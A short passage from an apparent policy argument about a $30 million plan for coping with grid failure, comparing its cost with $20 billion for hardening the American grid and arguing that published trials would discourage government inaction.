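The plan is unlikely to take much money from prevention, because $30 million is only 0.15% of the $20 billion figure for hardening the American grid. A greater risk is that a government would use the plan as an excuse to do nothing else. Publishing the results of honest trials would make that excuse harder to use, because a few days of pumping water and ploughing by hand would give officials a strong reason to keep the power on.
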